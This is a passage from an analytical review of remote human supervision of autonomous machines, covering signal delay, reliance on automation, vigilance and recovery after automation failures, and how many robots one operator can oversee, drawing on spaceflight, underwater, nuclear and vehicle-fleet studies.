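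A longer delay rules out only the decisions whose windows were long enough before and are now too short. If a supervisor needs 2.5 seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do, a one-second round trip rules out windows shorter than 3.5 seconds, and a one-minute round trip rules out those shorter than 62.5 seconds. The extra 59 seconds make no difference if the machine's problems all develop either within two seconds or over several hours, but if most take about 30 seconds, she can no longer intervene in most of them. To predict how far a supervisor will depend on a machine, an engineer therefore needs to know what can go wrong and how quickly, as well as the length of the delay.

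### Whether the machine has to decide

One objection to the fourth premise, that the machine must make the decisions that cannot wait, is that many of these decisions can be made to wait. If nothing around the machine is moving, it can stop and let the supervisor take as long as she likes. It doesn't need to detect a problem if she tells it to drive one metre at a time and stop after each.

The lunar driving study supports this objection. NASA requires its vehicle to cover six kilometres in 24 hours under remote control. At the average speeds in the study, that would take 2 hours and 21 minutes with a four-second delay and 3 hours and 25 minutes with an eight-second delay. People could therefore meet the requirement without help from automatic hazard detection, so a delay of several seconds need not force them to hand over the driving. However, the simulation assumed an uninterrupted link,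 and one operator flipped the vehicle in a crater, so the result does not show that driving this way would be safe.

A script is another way to avoid leaving decisions to the machine, because an engineer makes them all in advance. If yesterday's picture shows a rock and nothing has moved since, she can send a sequence of arm movements today that will work about as well as live control would have. But a script needs the scene to stay the same and the machine to be where the engineer thinks it is. After a drive over loose sand, the rover may be half a metre from its expected position even though the rocks haven't moved. Somebody then has to look at a new picture, or the rover has to measure its own position and adjust.

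A pause or a script helps little when the surroundings keep moving or the machine cannot safely stop. A delivery robot that halts halfway across a road is still in the path of traffic, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. Designers can give these machines a simple fallback, such as returning to the kerb or circling at a safe height, but the machine must then recognise when to use it.

Even when a decision has to be made on the spot, a person there may be able to make it. The astronauts in the lunar simulation could press an emergency stop, and did so when they thought the operator on Earth had not sent a command to avoid a rock or crater. They could act without signal delay, but they could not tell whether a command was already on its way. Someone in their position might stop a vehicle that was about to turn anyway, a mistake that usually does little harm.

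So the fourth premise holds only when the window is too short for the supervisor, nobody on site can act, and neither waiting nor a script written in advance would be acceptable. The machine then has to decide for itself. Whether waiting is acceptable depends largely on how much time is lost, which rises steeply with the delay. Luz and colleagues cite an exercise in which people had to help an otherwise autonomous robot every 24 minutes on average, for 5.6 minutes each time. If each call for help also involved a 20-minute round trip, the robot would spend more than half its time stopped.

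Perseverance could have stopped at its rock too. If its engineers had driven the whole 759 metres in five-metre steps, checking a new picture after each, the 152 signal round trips would have added less than seven minutes on the Moon. On Mars, at 20 minutes each, they would have added almost 51 hours, not counting contact gaps or the time the engineers needed to think. People could still have chosen every turn, but the delay made that so slow that the engineers preferred to let AutoNav steer.

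## Whether distance makes people rely on automation more

The argument about remote supervisors ends with the claim that they rely on the machine more as their separation from it grows. The engineers' choice to let AutoNav steer fits this claim. The claim could mean only that supervisors depend on the machine for more decisions, which follows from the earlier steps. It could also mean that they leave the machine more of the decisions they could still make themselves. This second reading is a prediction about behavior, and it could be false even if dependence does grow.

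### The sources behind the claim

Rindfuss and colleagues state that reliance increases with separation, citing one work on astronauts and another on air taxis and drones.

*Developing Decision Aids to Enable Human Spaceflight Autonomy* (Frank, McGuire and colleagues, 2017) describes a demonstration on the International Space Station of software that helps astronauts work without waiting for Mission Control. Astronauts normally ask the ground for help and wait for approval before acting, and many tasks take several exchanges. This works on the station because it is close to Earth, but if a repair on Mars took four exchanges, each with a 40-minute round trip, the crew would spend two hours and 40 minutes waiting for signals. Frank and colleagues want future crews to have software that can plan work, manage faults, recommend repairs and teach procedures shortly before the crew needs them.

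The "autonomy" in their title refers to the crew's autonomy. As a spacecraft travels further from Earth, decisions pass from the controllers to the astronauts, who are beside the equipment and can open a panel and look. Software helps them, but people still make many decisions. The work was a demonstration on a single spacecraft in low orbit. It did not compare how much people rely on software at different distances.

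Frank and colleagues' work does support the narrower claim that astronauts who cannot ask the ground for advice may come to depend on software for knowledge that engineers used to supply. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a project to build such software for spacewalks, which would reproduce and extend Mission Control's abilities inside the spacecraft or the spacesuit. Suppose the pressure reading in an astronaut's suit falls, and she cannot tell whether the suit has a leak or a faulty sensor. She may have to accept the diagnosis of software in her own suit because she is too far from any engineer to ask.

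The second work is a 2020 technical memorandum by Eric Chancey and Michael Politowicz, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center who study how people work with automation. Chancey's NASA staff page lists it as the first version of a "mental model approach" to designing and training for appropriate trust. Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie set out the same approach the following year in *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*.

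Chancey and colleagues propose that trust in a machine rests on beliefs about what it does, how it does it and why its designers built it. An operator uses her mental model, an internal picture of how the machine works, to predict what it will do. The more closely this model matches the designers' own, they argue, the better her trust will match the machine's abilities. For example, an operator who knows that fog closes landing sites will expect a drone to divert to another site in fog, but one who doesn't may mistake the diversion for a fault and trust the drone less.

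To test the idea, Chancey and colleagues suggest drawing the designer's and the operator's knowledge as two networks of linked concepts and scoring how many links the networks share, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (strongly related). An experimenter could then check whether operators with higher scores have better-calibrated trust. They presented this as a plan and wrote that their framework still needed evidence.

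They expect people to rely on more automation as aircraft operators move to the ground, but for an economic reason. Companies want each operator to handle more aircraft, which requires more automation, and moving the pilot to the ground is part of the same plan. Distance and automation would therefore increase together even if distance did not affect anyone's willingness to rely on a machine. An operator with 30 aircraft could not fly them all by hand even if they were nearby and her radio had no delay.

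Rindfuss and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper that seems more relevant, in which Kintz and colleagues describe a simulated air-revitalization task for studying how remote operators work with automation under communication latency. But Rindfuss and colleagues don't cite it to support the claim that separation increases reliance. They note that research on estimating trust from bodily signals had concentrated on people in the loop, and that some earlier experiments had placed people in the same surroundings as the machine. Their account of the field therefore gives little reason to treat the claim about reliance as established.

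### Moving the pilot to the ground

Two of these NASA researchers did compare levels of distance in a separate 2020 paper, though only in written descriptions. For *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility*, Chancey and Politowicz (2020) recruited 200 people in the United States through an online labour market. Each person read about one of five air-taxi services and then rated, from 1 to 100, their trust in its automation, their trust in its pilot or operator, and their intention to use it.

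| Who is in charge of the aircraft | Trust in automation | Trust in pilot or operator | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot on board | 66.6 | 67.7 | 55.6 |
| A pilot on the ground, fully responsible for one aircraft | 58.3 | 57.4 | 46.7 |
| A pilot on the ground, helped by automation on board | 61.9 | 61.5 | 56.6 |
| An operator watching many automated aircraft, able to take over | 63.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
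| A manager sending updates to many aircraft that fly themselves | 60.8 | 62.1 | 48.7 |

Only the first step on Chancey and Politowicz's scale of distance changes the pilot's location alone. The later steps add automation, and the last two also put one person in charge of many aircraft. At the first step, trust in the pilot was about ten points lower and trust in the automation about eight points lower. The difference in trust in the pilot is unlikely to be chance, but the difference in trust in the automation could be. Trust did not keep falling as the descriptions gave the automation more to do.

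The effect on people's intention to fly is less clear. The researchers' statistical model attributes a drop of about 13 points to lower trust in the remote pilot, partly offset by other influences. They found no significant effect through overall trust in the automation. When they split that trust into three parts, only beliefs about why designers had built the automation had a significant effect, and only in the group with a ground pilot fully responsible for one aircraft. That effect was an estimated drop of 5.4 points, with a range of uncertainty from almost zero to nearly 12 points.

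The participants imagined themselves as passengers, who would have no controls wherever the pilot sat. They may have disliked having a pilot who did not share their danger. A remote supervisor would not have that worry about her own machine. The study therefore gives some evidence that moving a human pilot away lowers the public's trust, but it cannot show how supervisors behave.

### Experiments with delay

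When experimenters added irregular lag to a remote-controlled robot's feedback, the people driving it through mazes and looking for targets became more frustrated and angry. Their workload rose, their performance fell, and they found the system harder to use. The lag had a greater effect than the difficulty of the maze, and the two effects seemed to add together.

An annoyed operator might hand more of the work to the robot to avoid struggling with it, or she might blame the robot and want to control it more closely. Frustration scores don't show which she would choose, and people driving by remote control have little opportunity to reveal their choice.

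Trust scores have a similar limitation. In a simulated search-and-rescue mission, participants worked with one robot and with two, some over a delayed link and others over an immediate one. The experimenters measured time, errors, workload, trust and usability. Trust scores from such a design don't show how many decisions participants would have handed to the robots if they could have kept them.

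Sousa Silva, Lieng and colleagues (2023) studied how delay affects people's opinion of a robot. They tested "performative autonomy", in which a robot behaves as if it were less autonomous than it is to keep people aware of the situation. For example, a robot that could work out for itself which of two tools an astronaut wants might ask her anyway. Performative autonomy made tasks take even longer when the delay was long, but it did not increase people's cognitive load.

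Participants considered the robots that acted less autonomously, and so asked more questions, to be better teammates. Delay tended to lower people's opinion of a robot, but less so when the robot acted less autonomously. This suggests that delay does not simply make people want a machine to get on with the job, because the extra questions should then have irritated them more as the delay grew. However, rating a robot as a teammate is not the same as trusting it with a decision, and people may like a robot that consults them but still delegate more to one that does not.

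Giving a machine more authority does not necessarily change how much people trust it, either. *Assuring trustworthiness of autonomous systems as intelligent and ethical teammates*, an editorial, summarises an experiment by Rebensky and colleagues in which people used four drones to search for enemy targets and find a safe route for a convoy. At the lowest level of autonomy, the drones only helped to detect targets. At the second, they also suggested whether each target was friendly or hostile. At the third, the participant had to confirm each classification, and at the highest, the drones went ahead with the classification unless the participant vetoed it. According to the editorial, performance, stress and workload looked better at the two higher levels, but trust did not differ significantly between the four.

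At the highest level, the drones made more of the decisions because the experimenters had changed the rules, as a company does when it automates a remote machine. This increase doesn't necessarily mean the supervisors' attitudes changed.

### What operators say about delay

Professional operators of remote machines can describe how they deal with delay, though they may not always do what they say. In *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 experts who work with robotic arms: four in nuclear maintenance, three underwater, three in bomb disposal and three in surgery. They started from the claim, much like one made by Rindfuss and colleagues, that an operator must delegate more to the robot as the delay grows.

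The underwater operators' experience supports that claim as it applies to dependence. With a fibre-optic cable, they have no noticeable delay and control the vehicle directly. An optical link from the shore has a delay of one or two seconds, so they can still steer but find the arm difficult to use. An acoustic link can have a delay of up to a minute, so they use it only for safety checks and high-level commands, and the vehicle has to do everything else on its own.

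Distance is not why those operators hand over control, though. Their cables are several kilometres long, and they prefer them to the wireless links. Another underwater operator had been working with a variable two-second delay caused by a fault, but his team kept control of the arm and learned to replace components and join connectors. These operators generally kept the decisions for themselves when they had a way to do so.

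The nuclear operators had little experience of delay, so they were predicting what they would do. With a moderate delay, they expected to move and wait, as Ferrell's operators had. With a long delay, they would use pre-programmed movements to bring the arm close to its target, but they wanted full control when it touched anything. One gave the example of starting a nut on a thread, when he needs to feel whether it is crooked. He was happy to let the equipment take control at times, "but not when it comes to actually doing the task".

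Operators' willingness to use pre-programmed movements also depends on trust in other people. One operator said that he and his colleagues write these movements, and a second person reviews each one and marks it as safe before anyone can use it. When he runs one, he relies on a colleague's check as well as on the machine.

The nuclear operators and surgeons interviewed all considered near-immediate control essential because their mistakes can do such serious harm. Some said they would refuse to use a delayed system because they could not be confident of how it would behave. Delay would make these operators rely on the machine less, because they would stop using it. Underwater operators tolerated delay more, partly because the worst likely accident was the arm damaging its own vehicle.

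Distance also led an underwater team to rely on people closer to the machine. Experts on shore sent instructions to an operator piloting the vehicle, at first with a delay of 7 to 15 seconds and in one trial with a delay of 24 hours. With the longer delay, the team needed clearer instructions, and the operator had to understand the mission well enough to interpret them. He said it became "more of a human experiment than an experiment with the robots". As in Frank and colleagues' plans for astronauts, the people further away left decisions to those who were nearer.

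Louca and colleagues scored what the interviewees needed in order to trust a system, and a thorough engineering understanding of its abilities and limits ranked first, averaging 2.54 out of 3. This fits Chancey and colleagues' theory that good mental models support appropriate trust. It also suggests that delay need not destroy trust if operators understand the machine well enough to predict what it is doing before the picture arrives. But all 13 interviewees were used to controlling an arm directly, and supervisors who have only ever watched a machine may feel less need to take over.

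For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals who make decisions about the autonomy of space robots. They worked for five different companies, mostly in management, and one had previously operated spacecraft. One interviewee described a mission whose operations last only a few minutes but whose delay is an hour or more, so the robot has to do everything by itself.

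The interviewees' other reasons for choosing a level of autonomy had little to do with distance. Large fleets favour automation because they would otherwise need too many operators. Computers built for space are often too weak to run complex software, which leaves more decisions to people. Several interviewees planned to start new robots with more human control until they had gathered data from space, and some would not accept autonomy that raised the cost of a mission. Robots on two missions with the same delay could therefore have very different amounts of authority.

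Some of the professionals trusted automation more than they trusted human operators. One did not want an operator "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and burning all the propellant. Another described a system that let people abort its operations. The company wanted this to increase trust in the system, even though an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. In another case, a team gave astronauts tasks that could be done without them so that the astronauts would feel involved. A manager who chooses automation because she doubts the operator may therefore still include a human control so that people will accept the automation.

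Crew members also seem reluctant to give up decisions. In a survey about artificial intelligence on long space missions, none of the 25 respondents favoured fully autonomous decision-making. Most had experience as astronauts or in analogue missions, which simulate spaceflight on Earth. They consistently preferred an AI that worked as an assistant under human supervision. Only about a fifth of the 123 people surveyed replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Preferences stated on Earth may also change when a crew is tired and messages take 20 minutes to reach Mission Control. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that experienced people welcome full automation once they expect long delays.

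The evidence that delay can increase dependence is strong, because delay physically limits what a supervisor can do in time, and operators describe running into those limits. The evidence that delay lowers trust is suggestive but weaker. Some operators predicted that they would refuse delayed systems, and delay lowered people's opinion of a robot teammate, which is slightly different from trust. None of these experiments held a machine's reliability constant, varied the delay, and counted how many decisions people left to the machine when they could have made them themselves. The claim that supervisors choose to rely on automation more as separation grows is therefore largely untested.

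### Why delay could change a free choice in either direction

A supervisor might rely on a machine more under delay even if she trusts it no more than before, because delay makes it more expensive to do the work herself. In the earlier example where each mistake costs £100, a supervisor with a good view should decide for herself, because that costs £12 per decision on average, including £2 for her time, while leaving it to the machine costs £16.

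Now suppose that waiting for a delayed picture raises the cost of examining each case from £2 to £7. Her accuracy is the same, but deciding for herself now costs £17. She should leave the decision to the machine, even though it is no better than before and she has no new reason to trust it. The rover's engineers let AutoNav steer for much the same reason.

Delay can also make it more expensive to leave the work to the machine, because the supervisor loses the chance to correct its mistakes. Suppose the same machine does jobs worth £10 each, and a supervisor with no delay can stop three-quarters of its errors in time. The remaining errors cost £4 per job on average, so using the machine is worthwhile. If delay makes every veto arrive too late, errors cost £16 per job, which is more than the job is worth. If nobody else can do the job either, she should leave it undone. The nuclear operators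 and surgeons who would refuse a delayed system may be reasoning this way.

Which effect is larger depends on the task. Delay should encourage people to use automation when mistakes do little harm and waiting does a lot, but make them more reluctant when mistakes are very harmful and a person could otherwise have stopped them. Researchers who test only one sort of task could therefore find either result and wrongly generalize it.

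A long delay also makes operators choose earlier how much to rely on automation. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) explains that operators planning missions for autonomous systems on Mars cannot confirm decisions in real time and have to tell the system beforehand what they want. They need to consider many combinations of resources and conditions. For example, a scientist who wants a rover to photograph two rocks could tell it to skip the second if its battery falls below 40%, or let it decide which photographs are worth the power.

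In the first case she has made the decision in advance, and in the second she has left it to the rover. A longer delay might lead her to write more instructions of the first kind, because she will be unable to correct the rover later. She would then depend entirely on the rover to carry out the plan but rely less on its judgment. An experiment that recorded only what happened during the drive would not show this change.

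### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To test the behavioural claim, researchers need to vary distance and delay separately and give people real choices. Some suitable equipment already exists. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming in the Aerospace Research Simulator* describes a mock-up of life-support hardware called the Air Revitalization Rack, with identical copies in Davis, California, and Boulder, Colorado. Its designers intended it for repair by people, autonomous machines and mixed teams. A participant could stand beside one rack in one session and supervise its copy in the other city in the next.

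Each person would take part under four conditions: beside the rack and at a distance, each with immediate controls and with controls delayed by eight seconds. The order should vary between people, so that improvement from practice is not mistaken for an effect of distance. Delaying the controls for someone beside the rack is artificial, but it would show what delay does to a person with a full view. In half the sessions at a distance, extra cameras should give the participant nearly the same view as someone beside the rack. Researchers could then distinguish the effect of a poor view from the effect of being elsewhere.

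The machine would propose a repair for each fault. The participant could let the machine do the repair, do it by remote control, ask a colleague beside the rack to do it, or postpone it. Operators use the last two options in practice, and without them an experimenter could mistake reluctance to work under delay for willingness to rely on the machine.

Most faults should allow at least several minutes to respond, so that even participants with the delay have time to do the repair. The main result would be the share of these faults that people left to the machine. A few faults should become unstoppable within five seconds. Participants with the eight-second delay would have to depend on the machine for those, so the researchers should count them separately.

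The machine should be equally reliable in every condition, and participants should see the same record of its successes and failures before they start. They would rate their trust after each block of faults, using a definition that distinguishes trust from willingness to use the machine. The researchers should also vary how serious the consequences of mistakes are, because the two effects of delay oppose each other.

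To find out whether people are merely saving time, the researchers could stop the mission clock during the delay in some sessions, so that waiting doesn't lower participants' scores. If people leave more repairs to the machine only when the clock is running, they are doing it to save time. If they also do so when the clock is stopped, delay must be affecting them in some other way, perhaps by making them less confident in their own control. If trust fell while reliance rose with the clock stopped, that would be the clearest evidence that the two can move in opposite directions.

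An experiment of moderate size would be enough. Suppose the change in the share of repairs left to the machine varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An experiment with about 32 participants would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of ten points between two conditions. It would need about 126 participants to have the same chance of detecting a change of five points. Both samples are larger than the 12 people in Rindfuss and colleagues' experiment but smaller than the 200 in the air-taxi study.

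Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how workload affects the way operators of several drones allocate tasks, and considered both trust and self-confidence. A study of delay should also include self-confidence, because an operator who trusts the machine slightly less than before may still hand it more work if the delay has made her trust herself much less.

A laboratory study would leave out the pressure of a real mission, where a mistake can destroy expensive equipment. Underwater teams could offer a useful comparison because the same people sometimes work over cables and sometimes over slower links. However, teams may choose the slow link for easier tasks, so comparing those jobs directly would be misleading. A better study would add a few seconds of delay at random during low-risk cable jobs, with the operators' consent and a way to remove the delay at once. Researchers could then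 record which movements the operators handed to the vehicle, which they kept making by hand, and when they asked for the delay to end.

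## Whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

Leaving decisions to a machine is less risky if the supervisor can catch the bad ones. To do that, she has to notice a mistake, respond before the intervention window closes, and choose a response that helps. If she notices 60% of mistakes, responds in time to 80% of those, and chooses well in 75% of those cases, she corrects 36% of the machine's mistakes. A slow link mainly affects whether she responds in time. Noticing mistakes and knowing what to do also depend on her attention and skill, and automation can weaken both.

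### Vigilance, complacency and lost skill

People are bad at watching for rare events. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a clock face in regular steps, and report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Someone watching video from a robot that fails once a week has much the same task.

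Complacency is a separate problem, because a complacent supervisor is alert enough to catch a mistake but has cut back on checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in a 1993 flight simulation. When participants had other tasks to do, those whose automation was steadily reliable detected far fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between good and bad spells. Participants detected failures well when monitoring was their only job.

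Checking less can be sensible. If a machine makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions and each check takes 20 seconds, the supervisor spends about five and a half hours checking for each mistake she finds. She may do more good by attending to another robot. This reasoning fails if a single mistake is serious enough, as when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

Even a supervisor who notices a failure may be unable to deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then expect those people to take over when the automation cannot do it. By then the operators are out of practice, and the situation is probably harder than those they used to handle. For example, a controller who last steered a delivery robot six months ago might have to back one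 off a tram line as a tram approaches.

She would also have to work out where the robot was and what it had been trying to do. Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem in 1995. People who have been watching automation are slower to notice that something is wrong and to take over. The name is confusing because such a person may still be on the loop in terms of authority, with a working stop button and plenty of time to press it, but have lost track of what is happening.

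### Automation and recovery from failure

In 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley studied people operating a simulated telerobot at several levels of automation. More automation improved performance while the automation worked, but made people worse at recovering when it failed and they had to take control.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They had found it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, including the telerobot experiment. For each study, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings matched, from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the opposite order). The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed. For the telerobot experiment, the values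 were 0.32 and −0.41.

Recovery suffered most when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In studies of this change, the average for recovery was −0.90. That would be bad news for on-the-loop supervision, where the machine chooses what to do. However, only two of the six studies of this change appear to have measured recovery, and members of the same team ran both.

Another remote task in the meta-analysis was controlling a simulated robotic arm, which Li, Wickens and colleagues studied in routine and abnormal conditions. In an early version of their results, each increase in automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but lowered situation awareness.

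Most participants in the 18 studies were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Crews ran test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automated help. More automation did not make them worse at handling failures, and on the researchers' measure it improved their awareness. In a separate reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems are fundamentally different, so experiments on simple ones are a poor basis for predictions about a power station.

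Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the software that guided the crews kept working. They also objected that the experiment was small and did not measure routine performance, and that the operators did report feeling further out of the loop as automation increased. They accepted that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings and called the question open.

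Their objection about the valve is a good one, and it suggests that both sides could be right. Software that diagnoses a jammed wheel should help a rover's engineers, but engineers who have come to depend on it may be slow to realise when the software itself misreads the ground. The nuclear experiment is evidence about the first situation, not about whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes.

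Research on cockpits and cars gives some further support to the lumberjack effect. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled weapon release and a computer found and identified targets than they did under full automation. A review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers who did other things during automated driving had worse situation awareness than people driving manually. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found many more glances away from the road under partial automation, while others did not.

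These results may not carry over to a remote control room. A driver whose attention has wandered can still feel the car brake, and her own safety is at stake. A remote supervisor doesn't feel the braking and isn't in danger, so she might do worse. But she might also do better, because watching may be her only job, and she may have colleagues beside her and software that flags trouble.

### When remote supervisors step in

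In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied how experience affects intervention. They used the software and interface from CSIRO's entry in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots underground. Twenty-seven people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each, by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have covered.

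The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who waited until nearer the point where the robot got stuck. Experienced participants knew the robot often freed itself, and they aimed their waypoints better. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage they had not recognised as a hazard.

After interventions by intermediate and experienced participants, the robot covered more ground than it did alone. After interventions by novices, it did not cover significantly more, and some made it do worse. Yet novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8 and well above the intermediates' 4.2. (Only 19 people gave ratings.)

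In the third tunnel, the robot did not get stuck, but late in the run it reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short one it had not. Few participants noticed, and the robot did better alone than with human help. People could see that a robot was in trouble when it stopped moving, but they had no such sign when it drove smoothly in the wrong direction. Many of the mistakes that matter most in remote supervision, such as searching the wrong building, look like normal operation.

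The differences between groups are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. Jiang and colleagues appear to have treated the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four. They also appear to have compared these runs with a single unaided run in each tunnel. Only five participants were experienced, so one or two unusual people could have changed the result. Nobody could intervene twice, so the experiment could not show whether novices would have recovered from a poor first attempt.

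Lin, Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how people supervise a real robot arm through cameras. The same 13 people took part in two studies, in which the arm sorted three objects into coloured boxes. In the first, the automation made no errors. People took an average of 116 seconds when they controlled the arm manually, 83 seconds when they made the large movements and the robot did the grasping and placing, and 44 seconds when the robot did everything under their supervision. All but one preferred to supervise. But people looked at the relevant parts of the screen only 48% of the time when supervising, compared with 71% when controlling the arm manually.

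In the second study, the robot made between one and three errors in every six actions, choosing the wrong object, choosing the wrong box or missing its grip. Participants had to correct each error before the robot completed the action. They failed in seven of 78 trials when supervising and in five of 78 when sharing control, a difference that could be due to chance.

So these supervisors caught most of the mistakes, even though they had looked away so much in the first study. But every trial lasted only a minute or two and contained at least one error, so the experiment did not test vigilance or complacency, which become a problem when errors are rare. When errors were frequent, five of the 13 participants still preferred to supervise and five preferred manual control. One liked more automation because "I can focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable". Twelve were more willing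 to use automation whose errors were easy to correct. That preference is reasonable, but easy correction doesn't help when a supervisor who is busy with other duties misses the error.

### Stepping in too often

A supervisor can also interrupt a machine that is doing nothing wrong. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people watch simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes each. Vehicles stopped for traffic lights, passengers or congestion, and sometimes got stuck. Participants had to decide whether to assign a stopped vehicle to another remote operator. They could see the vehicle's video, a timer and a message explaining the stop. After ten seconds, the video's border usually turned amber.

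In each session, the researchers left out the amber alert for one stop. People intervened more often without the alert, both when the vehicle was stuck and when it was only waiting. The researchers had expected them to miss more vehicles that needed help.

Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, and over half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. A simpler explanation is that people may have suspected a fault when the familiar amber alert didn't appear. The researchers had told them that amber meant the vehicle was expected to move again soon, so the alert was a reason to leave it alone. The stops without an alert also came at the end of a vehicle's run, which could have contributed.

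Either way, the amber border made people less likely to help stuck vehicles. Bogg and Birrell emphasise that it also reduced unnecessary interventions. That is useful if each intervention takes up another operator's time, but the missed interventions matter more if a stranded vehicle is blocking an ambulance.

The vehicle's message had the greatest influence on whether participants helped. They helped 92% of the time when the vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it did not. The 94% figure combines harmless stops with cases where a vehicle was stuck but did not request help, so it does not show how often participants caught a vehicle's failure to detect that it needed help.

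### How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor with several machines may be slow to respond simply because she is dealing with another one. Robotics researchers estimate how many she can handle with a measure called fan-out. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a machine can work well without attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long she needs to set it going again. Then

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

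If a machine can work for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 90/15 + 1, or seven. While the first machine runs, the supervisor can attend to six others for 15 seconds each and return to the first just as its 90 seconds end.

She can handle seven machines only if their requests never overlap. Some machines will need her early and others will take longer than usual, so a queue will form. The table uses a standard queueing model in which both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages, and she takes requests in order.

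| Machines | Requests that arrive while she is busy | Average wait before she starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 41% | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 53% | 12 seconds |
| 7 | 74% | 24 seconds |

If the average wait must stay below ten seconds, she can supervise four machines instead of seven. The wait also uses up part of the intervention window, as do the signal delay and her own reaction time. In the earlier example of a vehicle driving towards a lunar crater, the window was 7.9 seconds. A supervisor with seven such vehicles would on average take three times that long to turn to the right one, even with a perfect link.

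Simultaneous failures are worse. Machines in a fleet often share software, a network and the weather, so one cause can stop them all. If seven stop at once and each takes 15 seconds to fix, the last waits 90 seconds before the supervisor starts on it. If each must be working again within a minute, she can restart only four in time.

Distance lowers fan-out further by lengthening each interaction. Suppose the supervisor has to wait for three new pictures each time she helps a machine, and the link has an eight-second round trip. Her interaction time rises from 15 to 39 seconds, and fan-out falls from seven to three. A company that wants to keep one person on seven distant machines then has to make the machines work longer without help.

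*Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations* (Coovert, Prewett and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 18 studies of people controlling several robots. With more robots, people generally got more done in total, but they made more errors and tended to react more slowly. Coovert and colleagues concluded that performance was worse on many measures when people controlled more than two robots.

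How many vehicles one person can supervise depends heavily on the job. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, the main paper on their fleet experiment, Bogg and Birrell report earlier estimates of two to 12 vehicles and attribute the spread largely to studies that mixed monitoring with direct interaction. Their own participants only monitored. Moran (2025), in *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?*, reports their conclusion that one person can safely watch up to five. According to Coventry University, where Bogg and Birrell work, this applies to services such as driverless buses and robotaxis on fixed routes, not to private cars.

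The fan-out formula would have given a much higher number. Each vehicle in the experiment had a problem that might need help about once every ten minutes. Even if handing it over took 30 seconds, the formula would allow 21 vehicles. But it counts only the time spent helping vehicles that need it, and omits the time the supervisor spends checking that the others don't.

*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation, notes that some commercial models have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles. If each interaction takes 15 seconds, each vehicle in a fleet of 30 must be able to run unattended for over seven minutes. Engineers may well achieve that, but the supervisor would then have an average of two seconds a minute for each vehicle, which is enough to answer requests for help but hardly enough to discover a mistake that the vehicle has not detected. As the vehicles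 improve, a company can assign more of them to each supervisor, who can then know less about each one.

### Requests for help

If a supervisor cannot watch everything, the machines can alert her when they need attention. Most participants in Jiang and colleagues' study wanted the robot to send requests for help, and Bogg and Birrell's participants nearly always responded to such requests from vehicles. A request also means the supervisor does not have to decide whether a pause is normal.

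In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) tried to work out when a robot should ask for help. People supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. It succeeded in 97% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones, where obstacles stood in the way. The supervisor could let it try, or interrupt and collect the object with a joystick. The team earned three points when the robot succeeded, one when it asked for help and none when the supervisor interrupted. It lost four points when the robot failed.

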